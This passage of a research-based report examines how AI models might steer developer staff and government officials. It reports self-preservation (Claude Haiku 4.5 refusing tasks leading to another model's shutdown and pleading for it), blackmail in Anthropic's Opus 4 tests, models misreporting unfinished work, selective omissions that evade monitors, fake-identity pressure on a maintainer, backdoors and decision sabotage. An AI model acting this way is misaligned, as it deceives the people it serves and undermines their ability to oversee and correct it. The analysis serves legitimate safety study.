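The claim also assumes that companies add no new defences, and that assumption is now weaker. In 2025 most research on controlling untrusted models focused on detecting sabotage in code. OpenAI's September 2026 description of its internal monitoring suggests that at least one developer now monitors more broadly. Monitoring can catch an explicit threat, but Dassanayake and colleagues expect omissions to be hard to catch, because the monitor would need the missing fact to detect them.

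#### Could it lead to catastrophe?

The third claim is that a successful attack could end in catastrophe. A manipulated employee might help the model copy its weights to a server outside the company, or the model might persuade staff over several months that careful testing is a waste of time. The model could then spread across the internet, gather resources and cause harm through cyberattacks or biological weapons.

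It is hard to refute that this could happen, but its probability depends on several steps, each of which can fail. If there were four steps, each with a one in five chance of following from the last, the whole sequence would have a 1 in 625 chance. These numbers are invented, and the steps might be more closely linked than the calculation assumes, but a catastrophe would still require much more than a persuasive conversation.

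A model could steer people more slowly through the release summary. One misleading summary may put a flawed product on the market, which the company can withdraw. But if the successor has the same flaw, it may draft the summary for the model after that. Anthropic's February report mentions, in general terms, the danger that models used widely inside AI companies could distort the evidence people use to judge their successors' safety.

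Repeated steering also gives people more chances to notice it. Anthropic makes a similar argument about decision sabotage in governments, which means distorting the information and ideas that reach important decision-makers. To have a large effect, a model would have to choose what to show many people over many interactions without arousing suspicion. Anthropic considers this unlikely for Opus 4.6, mainly because it found no consistent tendency in the model to try.

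### An employee who wants a particular result

In the fourth route, the model follows the instructions of someone who wants to sway the decision, so it needs no goals of its own. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch might tell it to present the successor favourably. A colleague who wants the computing power for another project might ask it to make the six failures sound alarming.

If a manager signs a slanted summary, his colleagues can take his interest into account. They lose that protection if the summary appears to come from the company's shared assistant. He may be able to alter the assistant's standing instructions. Even without that access, he could request several drafts and circulate only the one he liked.

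Transformer describes a more serious version, in which a malicious insider takes over a well-behaved model and uses it to pass its weights to a foreign government or to launch a cyberattack. It adds that weak security at AI companies could give outsiders the same opportunity. Most of this concerns theft and hacking. There is little public evidence about employees who use internal models to sway their colleagues, so the main reason to think this route plausible is that it requires so little.

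A model may refuse to write something plainly dishonest, which gives some protection. Helpful-only versions, which are trained to refuse less, remove most of that protection. When Anthropic tested such a version of Opus 4.6, the model seldom refused anything, even when its standing instructions told it to refuse. The company says it doesn't generally use these versions for coding or ordinary advice, so an employee would have to make a special effort to draft a release summary with one.

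The test also gives partial evidence on whether a helpful-only model is more likely to mislead its users without being told to. Anthropic found modest increases in deception, self-serving bias and invented information. For example, the model was somewhat more inclined to mislead users when recommending AI systems. All the measures stayed within the low range of other recent Claude models and came from automated tests, so they support only mild concern.

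An insider could also plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). Anthropic had seen no successful attack like this and thought one was unlikely to work, but it was less sure that it would catch one in government systems, where it can observe less.

This route is most likely to fail when someone else can repeat the work. A colleague who asks an unaltered copy of the model to summarize the same results will probably get a summary with a different emphasis. A company can also check its records of who changed the assistant's instructions, and it can discipline an employee, who has more to lose than a model does.

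### When a model appeals to its own welfare

Suppose the company will retire the current model after launching its successor, and the model ends the draft with a request that the executives consider whether retirement would harm it. The executives might then delay the launch, even if the successor is safe.

In the study that Kahn reports, a real model made a similar appeal on behalf of another. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would lead to the other model's shutdown, calling them unethical and arguing that the model deserved an appeals process. It sometimes tried to talk the user out of the shutdown. The lead researcher, Dawn Song, did not know why it objected openly while the other models tended to act in secret.

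Such an appeal may be sincere, meaning that it reflects whatever the model has in place of beliefs and preferences. It may be correct, if the model has interests that matter morally and shutdown would harm them. It may also be manipulative. None of these properties establishes or rules out the others, since a sincere model could be wrong about its own nature, and a scheming model could use a true claim about its welfare to escape its restrictions.

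Dassanayake and colleagues worry about the last case, in which employees sincerely come to believe that a model has moral standing and that its welfare requires freedoms incompatible with the company's safety measures. The researchers take no position on whether the claims about welfare are true. They are concerned with disingenuous uses of them.

A model's self-descriptions are weak evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's reduced-refusal version of Opus 4.6 was more likely than the ordinary version to describe itself as feeling constrained by safety-related obligations, although the two differed by only a small amount of extra training. That training may have changed something the model was accurately reporting, or only its choice of words.

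Whether an appeal is manipulative is easier to judge, because it depends partly on how the model makes the appeal. If the draft states the request openly, gives reasons that the executives can reject and still reports the six failures, it is closer to ordinary persuasion. If the model makes the appeal only to the one engineer who has grown attached to it, or exaggerates the failures to delay its own retirement, it is exploiting a weakness or deceiving people, even if it really would be harmed. Haiku's appeal was mixed by this standard. Haiku was open about what it was refusing and why, but it also said it had formed a relationship of trust with the other model, and that claim could put emotional pressure on a user.

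A company could train its staff to treat every such appeal as an attack, but they would then dismiss correct ones too. Telling them to act on every appeal would give a misaligned model an easy way to influence them. The executives can at least consider the current model's welfare separately from its successor's safety, because the current model's welfare has no bearing on whether the six failures make the successor unsafe. That welfare may be a reason to keep the old model running after the launch.

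## How well models persuade professionals, and whether they have tried to manipulate anyone

A model can steer a developer's staff only if it can persuade people who know their subject, and it will do so deliberately only if it has some tendency to try. Researchers have measured the ability to persuade fairly well, though mostly on paid online participants. The tendency is harder to measure because a model may behave better or worse in a test than in actual use.

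### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who persuade others competitively or professionally. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The study included four experiments with 6,923 online participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either a person or a model, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

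| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | Models' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a £1,000 prize. For the coached round, they practised against the model that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching raised their persuasiveness by only about a point, which could be due to chance.

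In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude increased it by about 21 pence.

In the policy debates, the models seem to have won mainly by writing more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model sent 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The models also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across all the groups of people and models, the number of such claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness.

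Whether the claims were true mattered less. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasiveness less well, and participants who read a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so a conversation with a persuasive model could leave someone better or worse informed.

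A company could respond by requiring its internal model to answer briefly, as a request for a two-page summary of 300 pages of test results already does. But the slowed-down models still persuaded people about as well as coached debating champions did, and a model writing a short summary still chooses which facts to include.

The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This offers little reassurance about decisions made within days of a conversation. It is more reassuring about slow changes in what staff believe, but staff talk to an internal model every day, and Hackenburg and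 colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

The experts in these experiments were the persuaders, and they were trying to persuade members of the public. The results therefore don't show that a model can talk an AI researcher out of a view about her own research. The models' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. This hints that knowledge protects people a little, but the lead only compares models with human persuaders and doesn't measure how far the knowledgeable participants moved overall.

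The persuaders were also strangers to the participants. An engineer who has worked with a model for a year may trust it more than she would a stranger, which would make it more persuasive than in the experiment. But she also has colleagues she trusts, and a sceptical one could be harder for the model to beat than a world champion she doesn't know. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the models' advantage may not extend to human persuaders whom the audience already knows.

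### Politics, money and health

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers compared one-sided written material with a model that had a hidden purpose. Participants considered a public policy, divided imaginary money between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements.

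About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. For half of this group, it was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. For the other half, it was told not to deceive the participant or invent information.

The shares below are calculated from the paper's counts. "Firmer view" means someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the favoured side moved at least half of the remaining distance to full agreement with it. "Changed sides" means someone who leaned towards the other side crossed the midpoint.

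| Topic and outcome | Cards | Model with a goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: firmer view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: firmer view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: firmer view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was highly effective in finance, less so in policy and least effective in health. This is correct relative to the cards, but the cards' own effect varied a lot between topics. They strengthened the views of only 17 per cent of participants in finance, compared with 58 per cent in health. The model told to manipulate strengthened the views of 49 per cent in finance and 59 per cent in health, so by this measure it did better in health. The researchers acknowledge that the cards could explain part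 of the difference between topics. Finance does seem to be the topic where the model could most easily get participants to change sides.

Influence over money was weaker. In the finance studies, 62 per cent of those who interacted with the manipulative model put some of a small bonus into their chosen strategy, compared with 52 per cent of those who read cards. For donations to a political cause and purchases of a supplement, the model had no clear advantage.

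On policy and finance, the model influenced participants almost as much without instructions to manipulate as with them. On policy, it used manipulative tactics in 30 per cent of its replies when told to and in 9 per cent when only given a goal, but the extra manipulation made no detectable difference to participants' views. Participants tended to change their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it attacked an opposing group or tried to cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the counts of tactics are rough because the automated judge that made them agreed with human raters only 57 per cent of the time on difficult cases.

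For a developer, this suggests that a monitor that looks for threats and guilt trips could miss much of what changes people's minds, because a calm, one-sided argument may work as well. Staff may also be easier to persuade on an unfamiliar choice that involves numbers, such as how to divide computing power between two projects, than on a question they have argued about for years. That is a guess from the finance results, and an experiment on crowd-workers with a dollar at stake can't settle it. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's own summary of the research, King (2026) warns that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

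### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

*GenAI as a Power Persuader* studied professionals doing something close to their normal work. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, published by the MIT Sloan School of Management, 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in GPT-4's replies when the consultants questioned its advice.

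The more the consultants pushed back, the harder GPT-4 defended its recommendation. It first added statistics and analysis that supported its original answer. If consultants persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. If they continued, it combined claims about its own credibility with more arguments and friendly references to what "we" had found. The researchers call this persuasion bombing. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the amount of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about the number of claims makes this plausible.

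This is almost the opposite of sycophancy, since GPT-4 told users they were right but kept its original answer. If an internal model behaved this way, a safety researcher who asked it to justify a summary they doubted might get a more convincing argument for the same mistake.

Direct questions worked better for Redwood's researcher, as Claude models typically admitted to unfinished work when he asked about it. This may be because a question about whether a model ran a test has a factual answer, whereas a model can keep defending its judgement about the best brand to invest in. Newer models may also behave better than GPT-4 did.

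It is unclear how many consultants took part. Stackpole's Harvard Business Review article *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives 244. Walsh's summary describes the 72 as consultants who attempted to check GPT-4's output, so they may be a subset of the 244. If so, more than two-thirds of the consultants never seriously challenged the model. That would fit an observation by BCG's analysts, quoted in Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023), that even participants warned about wrong answers did not challenge GPT-4 when it made things up. They also found that about 90 per cent of participants performed better when they used GPT-4 for brainstorming.

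The study is better evidence of how GPT-4 behaved than of how it affected the consultants. Walsh doesn't report how many of them accepted a wrong answer, or how they would have responded to a stubborn human colleague. The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the model was a 2023 version of GPT-4 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend a recommendation when a professor attacked it. That is fair, because defending a position under challenge is manipulative only if the defence is dishonest or exploits a weakness, as empty flattery or false precision would. Explaining a sound recommendation at greater length is not manipulative.

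### Whether expertise protects people

Medicine offers better evidence, because researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

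Experience therefore helped a great deal, yet the most experienced readers still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The suggestions were bare ratings, with no argument or conversation, so the readers were deferring to the AI more than being persuaded by it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations, which might be expected to help clinicians catch mistakes, did not remove the effect.

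People's deference to wrong advice may have little to do with whether it comes from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. If people defer to plausible advice from anyone, a model makes the problem worse mainly by giving far more advice than any colleague could.

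Good advice helps experts too. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed more accurately with an AI's opinion than with conventional resources alone, whether they saw that opinion before or after giving their own. In two earlier trials by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnosis, but it did improve decisions about patient care, though these took longer. *AI Consilium* cites all three trials in its review of earlier research. A 2026 dermatology study is titled *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

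Developers' staff could be better or worse than doctors at resisting a model's wrong advice. They know how models fail, and they can often rerun an experiment or read the raw logs. But someone judging whether a new kind of model is safe has few comparable cases and may never learn the right answer, whereas a radiologist has seen thousands of mammograms and eventually learned what many of them showed. Research suggests that automation bias, the habit of over-trusting automated advice, grows as the advice becomes harder to verify. Expertise may therefore protect staff least when they make these safety judgments, which are the most important decisions here.

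None of these experiments tested an AI developer's staff, its executives or government officials. The BCG consultants are the participants most like managers, but their study did not measure how often GPT-4 changed their minds. Any estimate of how likely a model is to steer a safety researcher or a minister is an extrapolation from people in other jobs.

### Persuading on instruction and lying about work

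Even a very persuasive model may never use that ability for its own ends. Four behaviours are easy to confuse: arguing a case because someone told the model to, lying about its own work, manipulating someone in a simulation, and steering staff in real use. Evidence that a model does one of these is only weak evidence that it does another.

There is plenty of evidence that models will argue a case when told to. In all of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and in DeepMind's, researchers told the models which side to take. DeepMind also ran conversations between Gemini and simulated users. When researchers told Gemini only to help the user reach a decision, 1.9 per cent of its replies contained manipulative tactics. This rose to 22 per cent when they gave it a side to argue for and 65 per cent when they told it to manipulate.

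Simulated users are a poor substitute for people, and Gemini used these tactics about twice as often with them as with human participants. Still, the pattern suggests that the goal in the instructions causes most of the behaviour. A model left to help people decide for themselves would probably rarely use these tactics. GPT-4's conduct with the consultants is a partial exception, since the researchers describe it as defending its own recommendation when people only tried to check it. They attribute this to training that makes models engaging, which is plausible, but they can't confirm it from their logs.

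Models lying about their work is also well documented, and much of the evidence comes from real tasks. The Redwood researcher saw Claude models claim to have finished work they had not done, GPT-6.1 Astra gave OpenAI's staff unreliable accounts of its work, and METR has counted deceptive incidents. A developer's staff are more likely to encounter this kind of lying than any other behaviour in this section.

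This doesn't mean that these models were trying to change what their companies did, and the remedy depends on whether they were. Better checks on finished work would catch most false claims of success, but they could miss a model that was trying to bring about a particular launch, because it could select true statements that favored the launch.

### Blackmail and manipulation in simulations

The most famous example of a model manipulating someone comes from a test that Anthropic described when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model played an assistant at a fictional company, and Anthropic instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It read emails revealing that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values, Opus 4 tried to blackmail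 the engineer in 84 per cent of runs.

Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or acceptance. When it had more options, Opus 4 tended to email pleas to decision-makers instead. The 84 per cent is therefore the rate in one contrived situation, and it is almost no guide to how often an employee would be threatened. The test does show that a model could recognise a person's weakness in ordinary company documents and work out how to use it.

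In June 2025, Anthropic published a follow-up that tested 16 models from several developers and found that models other than Claude also resorted to blackmail. Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it stated that the situation seemed real than when it stated that it was in a test. This could mean that tests understate the danger because models behave better when they suspect they are being tested, but a model's remarks about whether a scenario is real may not reveal what drives its behaviour. Google DeepMind later found that scheming in similar experiments almost vanished once the prompts stopped stressing the model's goal, which suggests that the prompts' wording caused much of the behaviour.

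Anthropic has reported that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, no longer resort to blackmail in this test. This is real progress, but developers can train against a well-known failure, and models may recognise the scenario because it was widely covered. Passing the test is good evidence that a model won't threaten to expose an affair, but weaker evidence about omissions, flattery or slow pressure, which the test didn't measure.

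Anthropic reported a more worrying result with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a test with several participants, the company told the model to pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly. The model was more prone than earlier ones to manipulate or deceive the other participants, although nobody had told it to. In the DeepMind studies, Gemini also used some manipulative tactics when it was given a goal but not told to manipulate, even though its instructions ruled out deception.

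This test seems more relevant to a workplace than the blackmail test, because companies give agents narrow goals. An employee might ask an agent to get a proposal through review by Friday, which would make the reviewers an obstacle. How worrying this is depends on how often staff write instructions that leave out every other consideration. An ordinary request to summarise test results is quite different. The goal in this test came from the instructions, so the finding doesn't contradict Anthropic's judgement about the model's own goals.

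### An agent with fake identities

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute described an AI agent that used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, a person who decides which changes to accept into shared software. This case resembles the manipulation of a high-leverage user more closely than the blackmail test does. Manipulating a maintainer is an obvious way for an agent to change the software, because anything the maintainer accepts can reach everyone who uses it.

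An agent with fake identities can pose as several people. A maintainer who would dismiss one impatient stranger might give in if several people seemed to agree. Akbulut and colleagues included pressure to conform among the eight manipulative tactics they counted in their studies, but their participants talked to one chatbot at a time and could see that all the arguments came from it.

We can't tell from this case how common the behaviour is, and an agent could use such pressure just to complete its task, without any lasting aim. The tactic would be harder to use inside a developer, where people know their colleagues and the company controls the accounts. That protection could weaken as companies give agents their own accounts. A manager who sees four agents endorse a proposal might take them as four independent opinions, even though one model wrote them all.

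### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

There seems to be no confirmed public case of a model deliberately steering a developer's staff into a bad decision. That is only mildly reassuring, because the staff might not know they had been steered. Even without deliberate manipulation, staff and users can form strong attachments to models, and a developer can accidentally release a model that flatters people, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

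The best-known case of a model's influence on an employee dates from 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, was testing LaMDA, an unreleased Google chatbot, for discriminatory language and hate speech. Over months of conversation, he became convinced that it was sentient. As the Washington Post reported that June, he took his concerns to Google's executives, who investigated and rejected them. He then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of a US House committee. Google put him on paid leave and fired him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules.

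The case can be explained without assuming that LaMDA wanted anything. Lemoine's questions often contained the answer he expected. In the conversation he published, for example, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and it agreed. When the Post's reporter asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it replied that it did not. Lemoine said LaMDA had told her what she wanted to hear. If so, the same explanation fits its answers to him at least as well.

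Lemoine was a professional whose job was to find faults in the model, but neither that role nor his technical knowledge protected him. He risked his career for his conclusion and lost his job, so a chatbot far weaker than today's could contribute to a decision with much higher personal stakes than any in the persuasion experiments. However, he already held strong beliefs. He told the Post that he had reached his conclusion as a priest rather than a scientist, and another tester might not have been convinced by the same transcripts.

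His influence on the company was small. Google's executives heard him out and disagreed, and he sent about 200 colleagues a message saying that LaMDA was sentient, which did not persuade them. Their scrutiny worked partly because his belief was so unusual that anyone could notice it and argue with it. If a model persuaded a researcher to drop one test from a list of 50, she would appear to be making a routine judgement, and her colleagues would have much less reason to ask how she had reached it.

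## Officials who use AI models in government

Google's executives could judge Lemoine's claims partly because their own company had built LaMDA. Officials usually take advice from a model that another organization built, and its developer may see little of how they use it. A minister's or general's decisions may also affect far more people than an engineer's.

### How officials get AI advice

Some officials use public chatbots. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary until September 2025, used ChatGPT for policy advice and asked it which podcasts he should appear on. His successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, do not use chatbots for ministerial business, according to the reply to a 2026 freedom of information request. Both use AI privately, and Narayan has used ChatGPT for background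 research. Such research could still shape a minister's views on policy, so private and official use are harder to separate than the reply suggests.

Ministers who avoid chatbots can also receive AI advice secondhand. Tech.eu reports that the British government used a tool called Consult to speed up the analysis of more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector. If the tool grouped those responses badly, ministers would get a distorted picture of public opinion.

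Many agencies give their staff a government version of commercial AI, such as the Pentagon's GenAI.mil. In September 2026, Pentagon official Cameron Stanley said that up to 2 million people were using it each week, compared with perhaps 80,000 AI users in the whole department before its launch, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. These are an official's round numbers, and they don't show how many people use the platform for important decisions rather than routine emails.

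Some models run in classified settings. In February 2026, Anthropic described Claude Gov as a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a little extra training to make it refuse less in national security work. In automated tests, it cooperated much more often with requests that would normally count as misuse, sometimes beyond what the company intended. Its scores for deception and sabotage hardly changed. This is mild evidence that a developer can reduce refusals for officials without making the model more likely to mislead them.

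Officials can also get models before the public does, or get models the public never receives. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on 2 June 2026, set up voluntary government access to the most capable models. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the government gets its preview before any other trusted partner, and a classified threshold determines which models the order covers. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the preview starts 30 days before release. Three days after the order, a presidential memorandum committed the government to using the most capable models. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) supports that decision.

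The government has also tried to influence who else gets access. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more customers. Officials seem to have worried about the model's hacking abilities and about Anthropic lacking the computing power to serve both the government and more customers.

Even early access may not give officials the strongest models. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, complains that the best capabilities exist only in undisclosed models that AI companies' staff use. Officials who want to know what those models can do must rely on the companies, whose staff may have used the same models to prepare their answers.

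### Decision sabotage in major governments

Anthropic's risk reports list "decision sabotage within major governments" as one way a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks governments account for a large majority of the sabotage risk outside AI developers.

Suppose a defence minister's advisers use a model to prepare her daily briefing, and the model has an unintended aim of gaining wider access to military systems. It could omit one report of an AI failure from Monday's briefing and describe another as minor on Thursday. No single edit would change policy, so the model would have to keep this up for months, with several advisers, and make each edit look routine. Anthropic classes this as a high-frequency, moderate-complexity task, meaning the model must act often but no single step is especially difficult.

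Anthropic gives three reasons for thinking the risk is limited, and it rates their strength:

| Reason | Anthropic's rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no consistent tendency to try | Strong | The company's general alignment tests, plus a few "very lightweight" checks in simulated government settings |
| Governments use models in limited ways | Moderate | Governments adopt technology cautiously, and models lack a reputation for high reliability |
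| Someone would notice | Weak | Officials might see suspicious reasoning or inexplicable recommendations, but Anthropic can monitor little of this use itself |

Most of the argument therefore depends on the model's good behaviour in tests. METR accepted this reasoning at first. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, agreed that the government pathway added little risk and raised no significant objection.

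METR was less satisfied with the case for Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) "mostly" agrees with Anthropic about governments but finds a significant weakness in the reasoning, which relies on an alignment assessment that METR considered too insensitive. The assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, and the model might have recognised that it was being tested. METR also made a smaller objection, that Anthropic had not explained why misalignment that spreads from one conversation to another was unlikely to matter much. It dropped this objection after Anthropic revised its report in March, but kept the larger one.

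METR still agreed that the overall risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Nobody would have that reassurance about a model that only officials could use.

Anthropic's second reason has also weakened since February 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that its conclusions depend on the assumption that no major government relies on Claude heavily enough to give it a large influence on high-stakes decisions. The Pentagon is hard to describe as a cautious adopter when it has two million weekly users, though this doesn't disprove the assumption. *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (Rosen, 2026) cites reports that the Pentagon was relying extensively on Claude in its war with Iran. It also quotes the instruction in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy to accept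 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Legislatures may still be as cautious as Anthropic assumes, but for the American military, Anthropic's argument now depends even more on the alignment assessment that METR doubted.

### What outsiders can learn from the records

In March 2025, New Scientist obtained Peter Kyle's ChatGPT records under Britain's freedom of information law. In one exchange, he asked why small and medium-sized businesses were so slow to adopt AI. Readers can check whether ChatGPT questioned the assumption that adoption was slow or only gave reasons for it, and they can compare its answer with Kyle's later speeches. But the records can't show what he would have thought without ChatGPT, or whether his civil servants had already told him the same thing.

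Chat logs can show AI use that officials do not disclose. WVIA's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026) describes how a reporter obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations from local officials in Washington State. Staff had used ChatGPT for speeches, talking points and letters seeking government funds. Many of the resulting documents lacked the label that state guidelines require, so readers could not have known from the documents alone that staff had used AI.

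Pennsylvania has been less open. When the public broadcaster WITF asked more than two dozen state agencies for employees' ChatGPT logs, the governor's office refused, calling them personal working papers and internal deliberation. The state's open records agency largely agreed in February 2026. This keeps private the stage at which a model is most likely to change an official's mind. There is a decent reason for that, since officials who expect to see every rough question in a newspaper may stop asking frank ones. Melissa Melewsky, a media lawyer quoted by WVIA, points out that a policy written with AI would still be public. However, the finished policy wouldn't show which options the model had left out.

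US federal law is unsettled on whether the public can obtain officials' chats with AI models. National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?* explains that the Freedom of Information Act covers material an agency has created or obtained and still controls. Chats on a system the agency runs will probably qualify. Chats in an employee's personal account are harder to obtain, and those that only the AI company holds are harder still. A department's choice of supplier and storage could therefore determine whether the public sees how a model advised its officials.

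The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues that the public is entitled to know about the data and programming behind a chatbot's answers as well as the conversations themselves, just as it may know which people helped to make a policy. That information could help outsiders look for a systematic slant. But developers guard it closely, and an agency can't release it if it has never held it.

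Public records requests about classified use usually fail, because American law exempts properly classified information. If a defence official asked Claude Gov about the strength of a foreign army, outsiders would probably not learn the question or the answer, and they might not know which rules applied. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained in June 2026 that the legal interpretations behind American surveillance are mostly classified. He was concerned with spying on citizens, but the same secrecy would hide rules about how analysts may use a model's advice.

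### Whether government checks cover influence on judgement

People inside government can see more than journalists can. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* argues that oversight of classified AI will have to rely heavily on Congress, the courts, government lawyers, inspectors general and whistleblowers. It also argues that AI will make their work harder, because they already struggle to identify unlawful conduct in secret programmes and will now have to understand the models too.

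Inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and abuse inside American agencies, and can usually examine classified records. An inspector general could compare the minister's briefings with the original reports and find the AI failures missing from the briefings. But an official who follows bad advice in good faith has broken no law, and an inspector would need some reason to look.

Legislative committees can more usefully ask how an official reached a decision and what evidence she saw. Lawfare has criticised Congress and the White House for concentrating on public uses of AI while national security agencies work out their own uses behind classification. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy as it agreed secret safety measures with companies. *Bipartisan Senate bill would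 push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from October that would create reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors. Contractors' reports could reveal faults in a model, but they would be a poor guide to how much officials defer to it.

Procurement rules mostly concern what the government may do with a model. The $200 million contract that the Pentagon awarded Anthropic in July 2025 restricted some uses of Claude. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Rosen concludes that contracts are no substitute for proper rules on military AI. The outcome of this dispute hardly affects whether a model can influence officials' judgement, because it could slant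 a briefing under either side's terms.

A separate executive order from July 2025 comes closer by directing federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, with exceptions for national security systems. A truthfulness requirement could catch invented facts, but it would be less effective against summaries that are true and selective. A politically neutral model could also still favour its own interests.

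Internal AI policies tend to focus on the finished text. Pennsylvania's policy requires staff to disclose AI-generated content and have an employee review it before publication. A reviewer who checks each sentence for accuracy would still approve the minister's briefing, since nothing in it is false. Officials' exposure to a model's mistakes also depends on how much they use it. Koopman (2026) reports in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* that in October 2026 Britain's AI minister ordered changes to guidance that had urged civil servants to limit their use of AI. Whatever the reason for the original advice, following it would also have reduced that exposure.

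Records laws preserve evidence of influence better than any of these policies, but the evidence is useful only to people who later get access to the logs and know what to look for. Critics of government AI have also mostly focused on other dangers. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, discusses privacy and reliability, and warns that the preparation for high-risk government uses is "just not there". Reliability work would help if it included tests for what models leave out. None of these checks routinely measures whether officials reach different decisions after consulting a model.

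### The argument over secrecy

The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases (Toh, 2026, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*). A rule that applies only to public releases would miss decision sabotage by a model that advises a minister but is never released.

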